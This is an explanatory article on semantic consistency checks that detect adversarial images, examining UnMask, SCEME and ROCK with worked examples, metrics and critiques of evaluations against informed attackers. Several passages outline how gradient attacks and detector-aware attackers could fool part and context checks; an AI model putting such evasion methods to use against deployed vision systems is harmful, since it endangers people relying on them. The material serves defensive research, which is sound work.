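# Detecting adversarial examples by checking whether a prediction fits the image

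## What a semantic consistency check is and how it is judged

A semantic consistency check is a detector that compares an image model's prediction with other evidence about the same image or scene and raises an alarm when the two disagree. Its purpose is to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, often with changes people barely notice. The model being checked, called the protected model, may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, or an object detector, which draws boxes around individual objects and labels each one.

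*UNMASK* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of a bicycle that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels it a bird. A person looking at the altered photograph still sees a bicycle, because it shows a handlebar, a frame, two wheels, a saddle and pedals, and no beak, wing or tail. An ordinary classifier assigns a label without checking whether the parts in the image match it.

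### Adversarial examples and what attackers want

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives the usual definition. If a classifier C assigns a natural image x to class l, an adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to x but for which C(x′) ≠ l. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class t that the attacker picked beforehand, so that C(x′) = t.

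Three measures are commonly used to define how close two images are. The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change the image under the study's chosen measure. With ε = 4 under L∞, no pixel may change by more than 4 units of intensity out of 255. Budgets under different measures can't be compared directly. Freitas and colleagues tested values of 8 and 16 under L∞ but 300 and 600 under L2, because L2 combines the changes to all pixels.

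Attackers usually find x′ by optimisation. They define a loss that measures how far the model is from the mistake they want, compute how each pixel affects that loss, change all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack of this kind, also clips the image back inside the budget after each step. An attacker who knows about a detector can add its alarm score to the classifier's loss and minimise the total.

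Some attacks are visible to people. For example, stickers that look like graffiti can make a model read a real stop sign as a speed limit sign. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) simulated such attacks in *Connecting the Dots*, requiring the stickers to stay on the object's surface and have printable colours and a smooth pattern.

An object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, and Li and colleagues distinguish three attack goals. A miscategorisation attack makes the detector put an object in the wrong category, as with the stop sign. A hiding attack makes it miss an object, because its confidence drops too low or it treats the object as background. An appearing attack makes it report an object where there is only background.

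### The common form of the checks

The checks differ a good deal in their machinery, but they share a skeleton. The protected model M outputs a label for image x. A second source E supplies some other description of the same image. A score d measures how badly the two disagree, and a threshold t turns the score into a decision:

alarm if d(M(x), E(x)) ≥ t

For the bicycle, M(x) is "bird", so the image should show a beak, wings and a tail. E(x) is the list of parts that a second network found: wheel, frame, pedals. The two lists have no parts in common, so the disagreement is at its maximum and the check flags the image.

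Most of the variety lies in the choice of second source.

- Object parts: UnMask, the system of Freitas and colleagues, looks for parts such as wheels and beaks and compares them with the parts that the predicted class should have.
- Other objects and the scene: SCEME, the system of Li and colleagues, learns what normally surrounds each class of object, so that a "speed limit sign" beside a zebra crossing looks out of place.
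- Neighbouring frames: in video, a check can flag a frame whose label differs from the labels of the frames next to it, one of several earlier approaches that Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, review.
- Text: Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how an image matches a collection of general written prompts, using a model trained on images and text together, and look for abnormal patterns in those matches.

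Some limits apply to every semantic consistency check, however it is implemented. If the wrong label fits the evidence about as well as the right one, the check finds little disagreement. For example, a dog that a classifier labels "cat" still has ears, paws and a nose. The check can also flag unusual scenes that nobody has tampered with, such as a stop sign lying in a storage yard. Finally, the second source makes mistakes too, and the score does not distinguish them from the protected model's mistakes.

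### Why an attack should become more expensive

The argument for these checks is that they make attacks harder. Changing a single label is still fairly easy, despite decades of work on classifiers. Freitas and colleagues argue that it is much harder to manipulate all the image's features at the same time. To get the bicycle past their check as a bird, an attacker has to change the label and also make the wheels, seat and handlebar register as bird parts, all within the same limit on how much the image can change.

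Fooling two sources is probably harder than fooling one, but how much harder is an empirical matter. The second source is usually a neural network too, so it is open to the same optimisation. Yin and colleagues suspected that if networks extract the context and networks check it, an attacker should be able to fool both with a more complicated loss. They did find some added difficulty, as combined success tended to fall when scenes held more objects. The value of these checks depends on whether the added difficulty is enough to stop attackers.

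The usual theoretical motivation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ that the attacker's budget allows:

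E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second even at γ = 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature indicates the wrong class. Training for accuracy does not penalize the use of such features. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature."

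One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each training image a new class, perturbed it slightly until a standard classifier agreed with that class, and stored the image under the new label. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still reached good accuracy on the original test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns useful for classifying unaltered images. In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an attack-resistant model used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on those images had good accuracy both on clean images and under attack.

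Freitas and colleagues concluded from this that the protected model should use every available signal, since that helps accuracy, but that the check should use only robust features, by which they mean parts that people recognise.

In the definition above, robustness is a property of a function of pixels. "Has a wheel" is a robust feature when a person judges it, but a neural network that detects wheels is a different function, and it counts as robust only if its output survives the worst perturbation within the budget. Training the network on outlines of wheels, as Freitas and colleagues did, makes its output meaningful to people but doesn't establish that the output is hard to attack.

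The theory itself is also in dispute. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the dataset construction, then trained models on the results using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that learn from images without labels. On CIFAR-10, under whichever training method did worst, the robust dataset gave 79% of the accuracy obtained with natural images, and the non-robust dataset gave 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. They also found that the supposedly robust features mostly failed under a stronger attack, which weakens the case for building a defence on them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some non-robust features respond to the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two kinds do not separate cleanly. Ilyas and colleagues had left room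 for other causes of adversarial examples, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists non-robust features only as a possible explanation in its taxonomy of attacks.

A consistency check can still work despite most of this, because it relies on a weaker assumption, that a perturbation aimed at one model leaves the second source mostly undisturbed. Li, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples made against one training method hardly transferred to models trained by another, which gives this assumption some support. But their finding applies only to perturbations aimed at a single model, so it offers no protection against an attacker who targets both the model and the second source.

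### Detection rate, false positive rate and ROC-AUC

The detection rate, which some papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacked inputs that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold.

Suppose a check gives four attacked images suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean images scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

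| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images (2016)* explains that this area is the probability that an attacked image scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one attacked and one clean image. The attacked image scores higher in 17 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 17/20 = 0.85.

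ROC-AUC is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but anyone who deploys a check has to choose one. Attacks are also presumably rare. If ten of 10,000 images were attacks, the same check at threshold 0.5 would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. The part of the curve that matters in practice is therefore the far left, where false positives are few, and a check with a high ROC-AUC can still perform poorly there. On attacked stop signs, SCEME's detection rate was 93% at a false positive rate of 10% but 54% at a rate of 0.1%.

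So a good evaluation reports results at fixed false positive rates as well. *A Few Large Shifts (2025)*, which presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of one network, shows what false alarms cost: the classifier alone got 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, and the system with the detector set to a 5% false positive rate got 88.70%. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training (2019)* drops ROC-AUC altogether and first fixes a limit, under which the defence may reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. (That paper treats clean images as the "positive" class, so its true positive rate concerns clean images and its false positive rate concerns attacks. Its numbers are easy to misread.)

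Papers also differ in what they count. Li and colleagues compute SCEME's rates per image region, whereas Yin and colleagues count per image and flag the whole image if any region exceeds the threshold. If each clean image had 20 regions, and each region had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of the images would be flagged. The mix of test images also affects how results should be interpreted. Freitas and colleagues, for example, tested detection on sets in which half the images were attacked, and left out attacks that had failed to fool the classifier.

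Studies that take the attacker's perspective report another pair of numbers. The fooling rate is the share of attempted attacks that fool the protected model, and the bypass rate is the share of those that also pass the check. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that do both. For example, a 90% fooling rate and an 80% bypass rate give an overall success rate of 72%.

### What the attacker knows

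Each of these numbers is measured against a particular attacker, and attackers differ in what they know about the protected model and about the check. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models (2021)*, a review of the field, classifies these two kinds of knowledge separately, which avoids confusion.

An unaware attacker may know everything about the protected model but does not know that a check exists. An informed attacker knows of the check and designs the attack to pass it. If informed attackers also have the check's parameters (the trained numbers inside it), they can optimise against it directly. Otherwise, they can train a substitute check on similar data, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real one. Carlini and Wagner call these three attackers zero-knowledge, perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge, respectively.

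Whether the attacker knows about the detector can decide the whole result. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It was not a consistency check, but the same lesson applies. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an unaware attacker. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained model directly, with full knowledge of it, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

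For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2019)*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, tells researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. NIST also calls for tests against attacks adapted to the defence. However, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them (2021)* reports that the vast majority of the detector papers it examined contained no such test.

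Security researchers call attackers white-box, gray-box or black-box depending on whether they have full, partial or minimal knowledge, but papers differ on what that knowledge covers. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the full system, including any defences. The papers on consistency checks use the terms as follows.

| Study and its label | Knows the protected model? | Knows of the check? | Has the check's parameters? |
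|---|---|---|---|
| UnMask, "gray-box" | Yes, fully | No | No |
| SCEME, "white-box" | Yes, including its training data | No | No |
| ADC, "gray-box" | Its design, not its parameters | Yes | No |
| ADC, "white-box" | Yes, fully | Yes | Yes |

UnMask and SCEME both faced attackers who were unaware of the detector, although the labels suggest that SCEME's test was harsher. The labels also suggest that UnMask faced the same test as ADC did in its gray-box experiments, but ADC's gray-box attacker was trying to evade the detector. That makes it a more serious opponent for a detector than the attackers in UnMask and SCEME, even though it knows less about the protected model.

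## Checking object parts: the UnMask experiments

UnMask is a good first system to examine in detail because its second source of evidence is only a list of parts. Freitas and colleagues tested it only against attackers who did not know about the defense. Nobody appears to have published a test against attackers who did, but other researchers have built classifiers based on object parts and attacked them with full access.

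### How UnMask scores a photograph

UnMask runs two networks on each image. The first, M, is the ordinary classifier that UnMask protects. For M, Freitas and colleagues used two common designs, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced the final layers and trained the new ones to choose among three or five classes.

The second network, K, is a Mask R-CNN that finds parts. A Mask R-CNN is an object detector that draws a box around each thing it finds and marks the pixels belonging to it. Developers usually train one on whole objects, but Freitas and colleagues trained theirs on PASCAL-Part, a dataset of 9,323 photographs with 180,423 outlines of parts such as wheels, beaks and ears. The original labels are finer than necessary for the check (they distinguish 18 types of leg), so the researchers merged them into 44 parts.

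K makes many mistakes. Its mean average precision was 0.56, which Freitas and colleagues describe as in line with Mask R-CNN on other datasets. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the parts and is right more often about the ones it reports. K is also the slowest component, processing up to four images a second on one graphics card. It treats each part separately, so UnMask records that a wheel is present but not where it is or what it is attached to.

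A table called the class-feature matrix, V, connects the two networks. It has a row for each part and a column for each of 20 classes, with a dot wherever the class has the part. The column for M's predicted class gives the expected parts, fₑ, and K supplies the extracted parts, fᵣ. UnMask compares the two lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on either:

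s = |fᵣ ∩ fₑ| / |fᵣ ∪ fₑ|

Identical lists give s = 1 and lists with nothing in common give s = 0. The distance is d = 1 − s, and UnMask raises an alarm if d ≥ t. After an alarm it discards M's label and substitutes the class whose parts best match what K found:

new label = the class c with the largest Jaccard similarity between fᵣ and V[c]

The paper's text and algorithm differ on both rules. The text describes an image as benign when d is greater than the threshold, which would pass a bicycle labelled "bird" and flag a perfect match. The algorithm uses the direction given above, which makes sense. For relabelling, the text is correct, but the algorithm mistakenly picks the class with the lowest similarity (argmin) and compares the classes with the expected parts instead of the extracted ones. Since the expected parts come from the suspect label, that rule would not use the photograph at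 all.

These look like editing slips. An earlier workshop version, *Extracting Knowledge For Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep Learning* (Freitas, Chen and Chau, 2019), used fₑ for the extracted parts and compared the similarity, not the distance, with the threshold. The accuracies in the later paper would be very hard to achieve with the misprinted rules, so the experiments presumably used the sensible ones.

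### A worked example

Suppose there are four classes, with part lists shorter than the real ones:

- Car: wheel, door, window, headlight, mirror, licence plate
- Bird: head, beak, eye, wing, leg, tail
- Dog: head, eye, ear, nose, muzzle, leg, paw, tail
- Cat: the same as the dog, but without the muzzle

With a threshold of 0.6, UnMask would treat five photographs as follows.

| Photograph | M's label | Parts K finds | s | d | Alarm? |
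|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked car | Bird | wheel, door, window, headlight | 0/10 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Clean bird, half hidden | Bird | head, leg, tail | 3/6 | 0.50 | No |
| Attacked dog | Bird | head, eye, ear, leg, paw, tail | 4/8 | 0.50 | No |
| Attacked dog | Cat | head, eye, ear, leg, paw, tail | 6/7 | 0.14 | No |
| Clean car with a visible driver | Car | wheel, door, window, headlight, head, eye, arm, hair | 4/10 | 0.60 | Yes |

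As with the bicycle labelled "bird", relabelling works for the attacked car, because the car's extracted parts match "car" at 4/6 and every other class at zero.

The half-hidden bird and the dog labelled "bird" have the same distance, so any threshold that flags one also flags the other. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would flag both. Relabelling would then leave the bird's label unchanged, since "bird" is still its best match. But it would change the dog's label to "cat", which has a similarity of 6/7 compared with 6/8 for "dog", because K missed the nose and muzzle.

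The last row shows a false alarm caused by a second object: the driver's parts make the image a worse match for a car. Freitas and colleagues avoided this by testing only photographs containing a single class, which they say gave a more controlled environment. Images from a street camera would not be limited to one class.

### The photographs and the attacks

Freitas and colleagues assembled more than 21,000 images from PASCAL-Part, PASCAL VOC 2010, ImageNet and Flickr. They trained K on PASCAL-Part and M on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. They used the Flickr photographs for testing, and compared image fingerprints to make sure that none duplicated an ImageNet or PASCAL VOC image.

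The UnMask experiments use four sets of classes, two with three classes and two with five. The feature overlap reported for each set ranges from 6.89% to 50% and corresponds to the share of parts that belong to more than one class. In CS3a, the set with the least overlap, that would be 2 of 29 parts.

None of the four sets includes bicycles, even though the paper's main illustration is a bicycle mistaken for a bird. The matrix also has no row for a frame or pedals, and a data conversion error labeled handlebars as "hand". The researchers point out that this error hardly matters because they did not use the affected classes.

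The attacks were PGD and MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM is similar to PGD but has momentum, so each step follows an accumulated total of earlier gradients as well as the current one. This makes the perturbation more likely to fool other networks too. Freitas and colleagues ran each attack at both L∞ budgets (8 and 16) and both L2 budgets (300 and 600). All attacks were untargeted and aimed only at M.

### How many attacks it detected

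On CS3a, with DenseNet121 as the protected model, UnMask's ROC-AUC was between 0.95 and 0.97 for all eight combinations of attack and budget. The headline result, a detection rate of 96.75% at a false positive rate of 9.66%, comes from one attack on the same class set, MI-FGSM under L2 with a budget of 300. That test used about 2,350 attacked photographs and the same number of clean ones, so UnMask missed roughly 76 attacks and flagged roughly 227 clean photographs.

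Because half the test images were attacks, about 91% of the alarms were real. If only one image in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 images:

- 100 are attacks, and the check catches about 97 of them
- 99,900 are clean, and the check flags about 9,650 of them
- 97 of roughly 9,750 alarms are real, or about 1%

A person reviewing the alarms by hand would check about 100 photographs to find one attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a hundredth of the reported figure, without lowering the detection rate. The headline result doesn't show how many attacks UnMask would still catch at that false positive rate.

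UnMask could reduce the harm from false alarms by relabelling flagged images automatically, because a flagged clean image often gets its original label back. Accuracy on clean images dropped from 0.97 or 0.98 without UnMask to between 0.91 and 0.94 with it. If the threshold was similar to the one used for the headline result, about half or more of the false alarms on CS3a did no harm. Still, three to six points of accuracy on ordinary images is a lot to give up for protection against attacks that rarely happen.

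### How well relabelling worked

To test relabelling, Freitas and colleagues used only attacked images and counted how often UnMask chose the right class. These are the results for ResNet50, in order of feature overlap, with clean images for comparison.

| Class set | Feature overlap | Clean | PGD, L2 600 | PGD, L∞ 16 | MI-FGSM, L∞ 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS3a, 3 classes | 6.89% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
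| CS5a, 5 classes | 23.53% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| CS5b, 5 classes | 29.41% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CS3b, 3 classes | 50.00% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The highest accuracy was 0.93, for DenseNet121 on CS3a under the weaker L2 version of PGD. Under the L∞ attacks with a budget of 16, accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. That is still far better than no defence, since MI-FGSM at that budget reduced the unprotected ResNet50's accuracy to zero.

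But none of these attacks was aimed at K. Relabelling depends on the parts K finds, so a drop from above 0.9 to 0.55 means that perturbations designed for M also damaged K's output. Freitas and colleagues similarly attribute MI-FGSM's success to better transfer between networks. (They call it a single-step attack, which is true of an attack in their workshop version but not of MI-FGSM.) So K, the second source, stayed mostly undisturbed under the L2 attacks, as consistency checks require, but much less so under the stronger L∞ ones.

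Detection did not degrade in the same way, and its ROC-AUC on CS3a was still about 0.96 for the stronger L∞ attacks. This is probably because detection only requires the lists to disagree, whereas relabelling requires K to be right. If a perturbation makes K output arbitrary parts, or none, the result probably won't match the wrong label either. An attacker who is unaware of the defence and disrupts K by accident may therefore make detection more likely, whereas an informed attacker would change K's output to match the wrong label.

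The paper also compares UnMask with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images to label them correctly. Averaged over the eight attacks, UnMask's accuracy was 31.18 percentage points higher. For ResNet50, the gap averaged about 62 points under the L∞ version of MI-FGSM but only 10 to 12 points under the weaker L2 attacks.

I would not read the average as showing that part checks are the stronger defence.

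The attackers had full access to the classifier they were attacking. The adversarially trained classifier's near-zero scores against MI-FGSM suggest that they attacked it directly too, whereas K was exposed only to the side effects of an attack on M. Adversarial training also used perturbations with a budget of 4, while the L∞ tests used budgets of 8 and 16.

### Why overlap between classes matters

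The distance score compares only two lists, the parts K found and the parts of the predicted class. Adding boats to a set of cars and birds therefore doesn't change how many parts a car shares with a bird. Detection depends on how many parts the true class shares with the wrong label, so Freitas and colleagues emphasise feature overlap over the number of classes. Their detection curves support this, as UnMask did better on CS5a, with five classes and 23.53% overlap, than on CS3b, with three classes and 50% overlap.

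The evidence is weaker for relabelling. Every extra class is another candidate for the new label, so the number of classes should matter too. Freitas and colleagues point out that under MI-FGSM with an L∞ budget of 8, accuracy was higher on CS5a (0.79) than on CS3b (0.77). But CS5b also has less overlap than CS3b, and with ResNet50 it did worse than CS3b in every test. Four class sets are too few to separate the effects of overlap, class count and the particular classes chosen.

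A small experiment in *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning* (Xiong, 2021), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adds some support for the importance of overlap. It used only dogs and birds, which share many parts. With DenseNet121 under the stronger L∞ version of MI-FGSM, UnMask chose the right class 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is rough because the classifier had only a few hundred training images.

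Freitas and colleagues respond to the problem of overlap by arguing that performing well when overlap is low is enough, because in many settings confusing a dog with a cat matters little compared with confusing a car with a person. They add that users can choose classes to keep overlap low.

The reply works for some applications. A system that only has to tell people from vehicles has classes with few parts in common, and confusing the two could be disastrous. But objects with similar parts can call for very different responses, as with a stop sign and a speed limit sign, which are both flat plates on poles. Users also can't always choose the classes, since a driving system has to recognise whatever signs are on the road. An attacker who suspects a part check can aim for a wrong label with similar parts. These experiments used untargeted attacks, so they did not test that strategy.

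Larger sets of classes make the difficulty worse. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled parts for all 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet and found that head, body, foot and tail were enough for most four-legged animals. If a matrix used those names, many of the animals would have identical lists, and a check like UnMask could not detect when a classifier confused one with another. Some things have hardly any parts. The researchers labelled the whole flatworm as its only part, so checking for that part would amount to classifying the animal a second time.

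The labels also take a lot of work to produce. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours labelling 91,000 new images, or roughly five minutes per image. Existing general-purpose segmentation models could not divide objects into correctly named parts without training on the new labels. In the 2019 version of their paper, Freitas and colleagues had already listed the effort of annotation as a problem to work on.

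### Re-runs and the missing test

Xiong's thesis appears to be the only published re-run of UnMask by someone outside the original team. It reports relabelling accuracy but no detection rates. For DenseNet121, all 16 of its PGD results round to the figures that Freitas and colleagues published. Two networks trained again from scratch would normally produce more variation than that, so Xiong probably reused a good deal of the original system. The thesis is better evidence that the published calculations can be repeated than that a fresh implementation would perform equally well. (Its prose also has the threshold the wrong way round.)

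Xiong then replaced the protected model, M, with a ResNet101 containing four denoising blocks, which smooth out irregular patterns inside the network, and left K unchanged. Average accuracy after relabelling rose from 80.48% to 87.01%, and under the stronger L∞ version of MI-FGSM it rose from 61.88% to 77.42%. Some of the gain may have come from attacks that no longer fooled M, and some from perturbations that disturbed K less. Either way, UnMask's results depend on which classifier the unaware attacker targets.

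Xiong's attackers did not know about the check either. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, point out that Freitas and colleagues did not evaluate UnMask against an informed attacker. No such test seems to have appeared since, so UnMask's resistance to informed attackers is unknown. Researchers have carried out informed attacks on AmI, a detector based on face attributes.

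An attacker who has K's parameters can optimise against both K and M. In the worked example, a car labelled "bird" passes if s is above 0.4. The attacker could make K miss the four car parts and report a head, a wing and a tail. Three of the six bird parts would then match, which is enough to raise s to 0.5 and avoid an alarm.

### Part-based classifiers under direct attack

The closest evidence comes from classifiers that use parts to decide on the label. To fool one of these, an attacker has to make it detect parts that indicate the wrong class, which is also most of what an informed attacker would have to do to K.

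Sitawarin and colleagues built their system from two networks. The first assigns every pixel to a part or to the background. The second is a tiny classifier that receives only a compressed version of this part map. One design shrinks the map to a grid of 4 × 4 cells, and another reduces each part to a confidence score, a position and a size. The team made every step differentiable, so that an attacker could follow gradients from the final label back to the pixels, and trained the whole system on attacked images.

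They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, which had an L∞ budget of 8 and full access to the model. On 11 broad categories from an earlier part dataset, an ordinary ResNet-50 with 90.6% clean accuracy correctly classified 7.7% of attacked images. The version using positions and sizes had 90.8% clean accuracy and correctly classified 24.1%. On the task of telling people from vehicles, accuracy under attack rose from 52.5% to 63.0%.

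So using parts helped, even against attackers with full knowledge of the system. But on the 11 categories, three-quarters of attacked images were still mislabeled. Sitawarin and colleagues also examined how successful attacks changed the part maps. The outlines of the parts mostly stayed correct, but most of the object's pixels were assigned to parts of the wrong class. This is a problem for a check like UnMask, which uses only the names of the parts and ignores their outlines.

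*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes ROCK, a system that takes the arrangement of parts into account. ROCK also begins by marking parts. For each class, it then keeps the largest connected patch of each part and checks which patches touch. For example, a bird's torso should touch its head and legs. Each correct connection adds to the class's score, and connections that were more common in the training images add more. ROCK predicts the class with the highest score.

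ROCK is especially useful here because its developers tested it against both unaware and informed attackers. These are its accuracies on ten classes from PASCAL-Part, without adversarial training.

| Attack | L∞ budget | ROCK | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| PGD aimed at ResNet-50, then shown to ROCK | 8 | 50.0% | not applicable |
| Strongest attack designed for each model | 1 | 28.2% | 3.5% |
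| Strongest attack designed for each model | 2 | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 2 | 5.7% | 0.0% |

ROCK answered correctly half the time against the unaware attacker with a budget of 8, but less than a tenth of the time against the informed attacker with a budget of 2. Transfer attacks were more effective when they came from a classifier with nearly the same internal design as ROCK, and these reduced ROCK's accuracy to 29.5%.

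The informed attacks had to get around ROCK's test for touching parts, which has no gradient to follow. The researchers tried five approaches, including making the part network report another object's parts, making it report only background, and ignoring the test while attacking the rest of the score. The table shows results for whichever attack did best. Even so, Li, Liu and colleagues, a team that includes two of ROCK's developers, later warned that the step without a gradient could lead researchers to overestimate ROCK's robustness.

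That concern affects a large share of the benefit. At a budget of 1, a version that marked whole objects instead of parts was right on 14.4% of images. Marking parts raised this to 19.4%. Adding the connection rules, the step that gradient attacks cannot pass through, brought the larger improvement, to 27.5%. But ROCK also beat ordinary classifiers against attacks that use no gradients and only query the model many times, although those attacks were much weaker. One of them left ROCK right on 52.3% of images at a budget of 8.

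With adversarial training, using object parts still helped, but less. On 125 classes under AutoAttack with a budget of 8, ROCK classified 17.3% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 11.5%.

These results don't measure UnMask directly. An attacker would have to fool both M and K with the same perturbation, which should be harder than fooling either alone. But M adds little resistance, since several of the unaware attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. K had no adversarial training, so the fairer comparison is with the version of ROCK that also had none. Attacks defeated ROCK with budgets of 1 and 2, while Freitas and colleagues allowed their attackers 8 and 16.

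## Checking the rest of the scene: experiments with unaware attackers

A check like UnMask can't tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign by their parts, but stop signs stand at junctions, near stop lines and street nameplates, where speed limit signs are rare. A check that uses the rest of the scene could catch an attack that makes a classifier mistake one sign for the other, and training it wouldn't require people to outline thousands of object parts such as wheels and beaks.

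A group at the University of California, Riverside, built two checks on this idea. SCEME, by Li and colleagues, uses features from inside the object detector. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, present SCENE-BERT, which uses only the labels and rough positions that the detector reports. Both systems faced only unaware attackers, who had full knowledge of the object detector. (Yin and colleagues later designed ADC specifically to get past context checks.)

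### Co-occurrence in a small example

The simplest model of context is co-occurrence, or how often two kinds of object appear in the same image. Suppose a developer counts pairs of labels in 1,000 training photographs of streets, homes and farms:

- Car and person: 150
- Car and traffic light: 120
- Person and traffic light: 100
- Sofa and person: 90
- Truck and person: 70
- Truck and traffic light: 60
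- Boat and person: 40
- Cow and person: 30
- Sofa and traffic light: 0
- Boat and cow: 0

The check finds the rarest pair of labels in a new image and flags the image if that pair appeared in fewer than 1% of the training photographs.

| Photograph | Labels reported | Rarest pair | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean street | truck, traffic light, person | truck and traffic light, 6% | No |
| Same street, truck mislabelled as a sofa | sofa, traffic light, person | sofa and traffic light, 0% | Yes |
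| Same street, truck mislabelled as a car | car, traffic light, person | person and traffic light, 10% | No |
| Lone truck, mislabelled as a sofa | sofa | none | No |
| Same street, person hidden | truck, traffic light | truck and traffic light, 6% | No |
| Clean farm scene with a boat | person, cow, boat | boat and cow, 0% | Yes |

The check catches one attack out of four. Swapping the truck for a car raises the score from 6% to 10%, so the attacked photograph looks more ordinary than the original. An attacker can change the lone truck's label to anything without being detected, because there is no other label to compare it with. Hiding an object can never trigger an alarm under this rule, since removing a label only removes pairs. The check also raises a false alarm on the unaltered farm photograph.

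The lone-object problem matters more for some sets of photographs than for others. The Riverside group used two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced COCO, over 60% of VOC images contain only one category of object, compared with 10% of COCO images. VOC images contain 2.3 objects on average, and COCO images contain 7.7.

### How SCEME works

SCEME protects Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes regions, which are rectangles that might contain an object, usually several for each object. The second stage classifies each region and adjusts its edges. Li and colleagues considered only attacks on the second stage because they knew of none on the first.

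To classify a region, Faster R-CNN computes a list of numbers, r, that describes its appearance. SCEME takes these lists and builds a graph in which every region is a node, one extra node represents the whole image, and every node connects to every other. The connections can carry four kinds of context:

- Same object: several regions on one object should get the same label.
- Other objects: some classes tend to appear together, in typical positions and at typical relative sizes.
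- Background: objects tend to appear against particular backgrounds, such as boats on water.
- Whole scene: an object should suit the image overall.

The training data doesn't record which kind of context connects two regions, so SCEME learns how much weight to give each region when it updates another. Li and colleagues adapted this from *Structure Inference Net* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an object detector designed to avoid mistakes such as labelling boats on a river as cars. In that detector, the influence of region j on region i is the product of two learned terms, one based on their relative position and size and the other on their appearance. Adding context to Faster R-CNN in this way raised mean average precision on a VOC test set from 0.732 to 0.760.

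SCEME then combines the weighted information from the other regions into a single message, v, and uses it to update r. The update uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of its old state to keep when new information arrives. In the version that Liu and colleagues give, rewritten here with SCEME's symbols, the steps are:

γᵣ = σ(Wᵣ[v, r])

γᵤ = σ(Wᵤ[v, r])

r̃ = tanh(Wv + U(γᵣ ⊙ r))

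new r = γᵤ ⊙ r + (1 − γᵤ) ⊙ r̃

The matrices W, Wᵣ, Wᵤ and U hold learned weights, σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate, γᵣ, controls how much of the old description goes into the proposed replacement, r̃. The update gate, γᵤ, then sets the mix of the old description and the replacement. If one entry of r is 0.8 and its proposed replacement is 0.2, an update gate of 0.9 gives 0.74 and an update gate of 0.3 gives 0.38. The gate values therefore reflect how strongly the surroundings changed the region's description.

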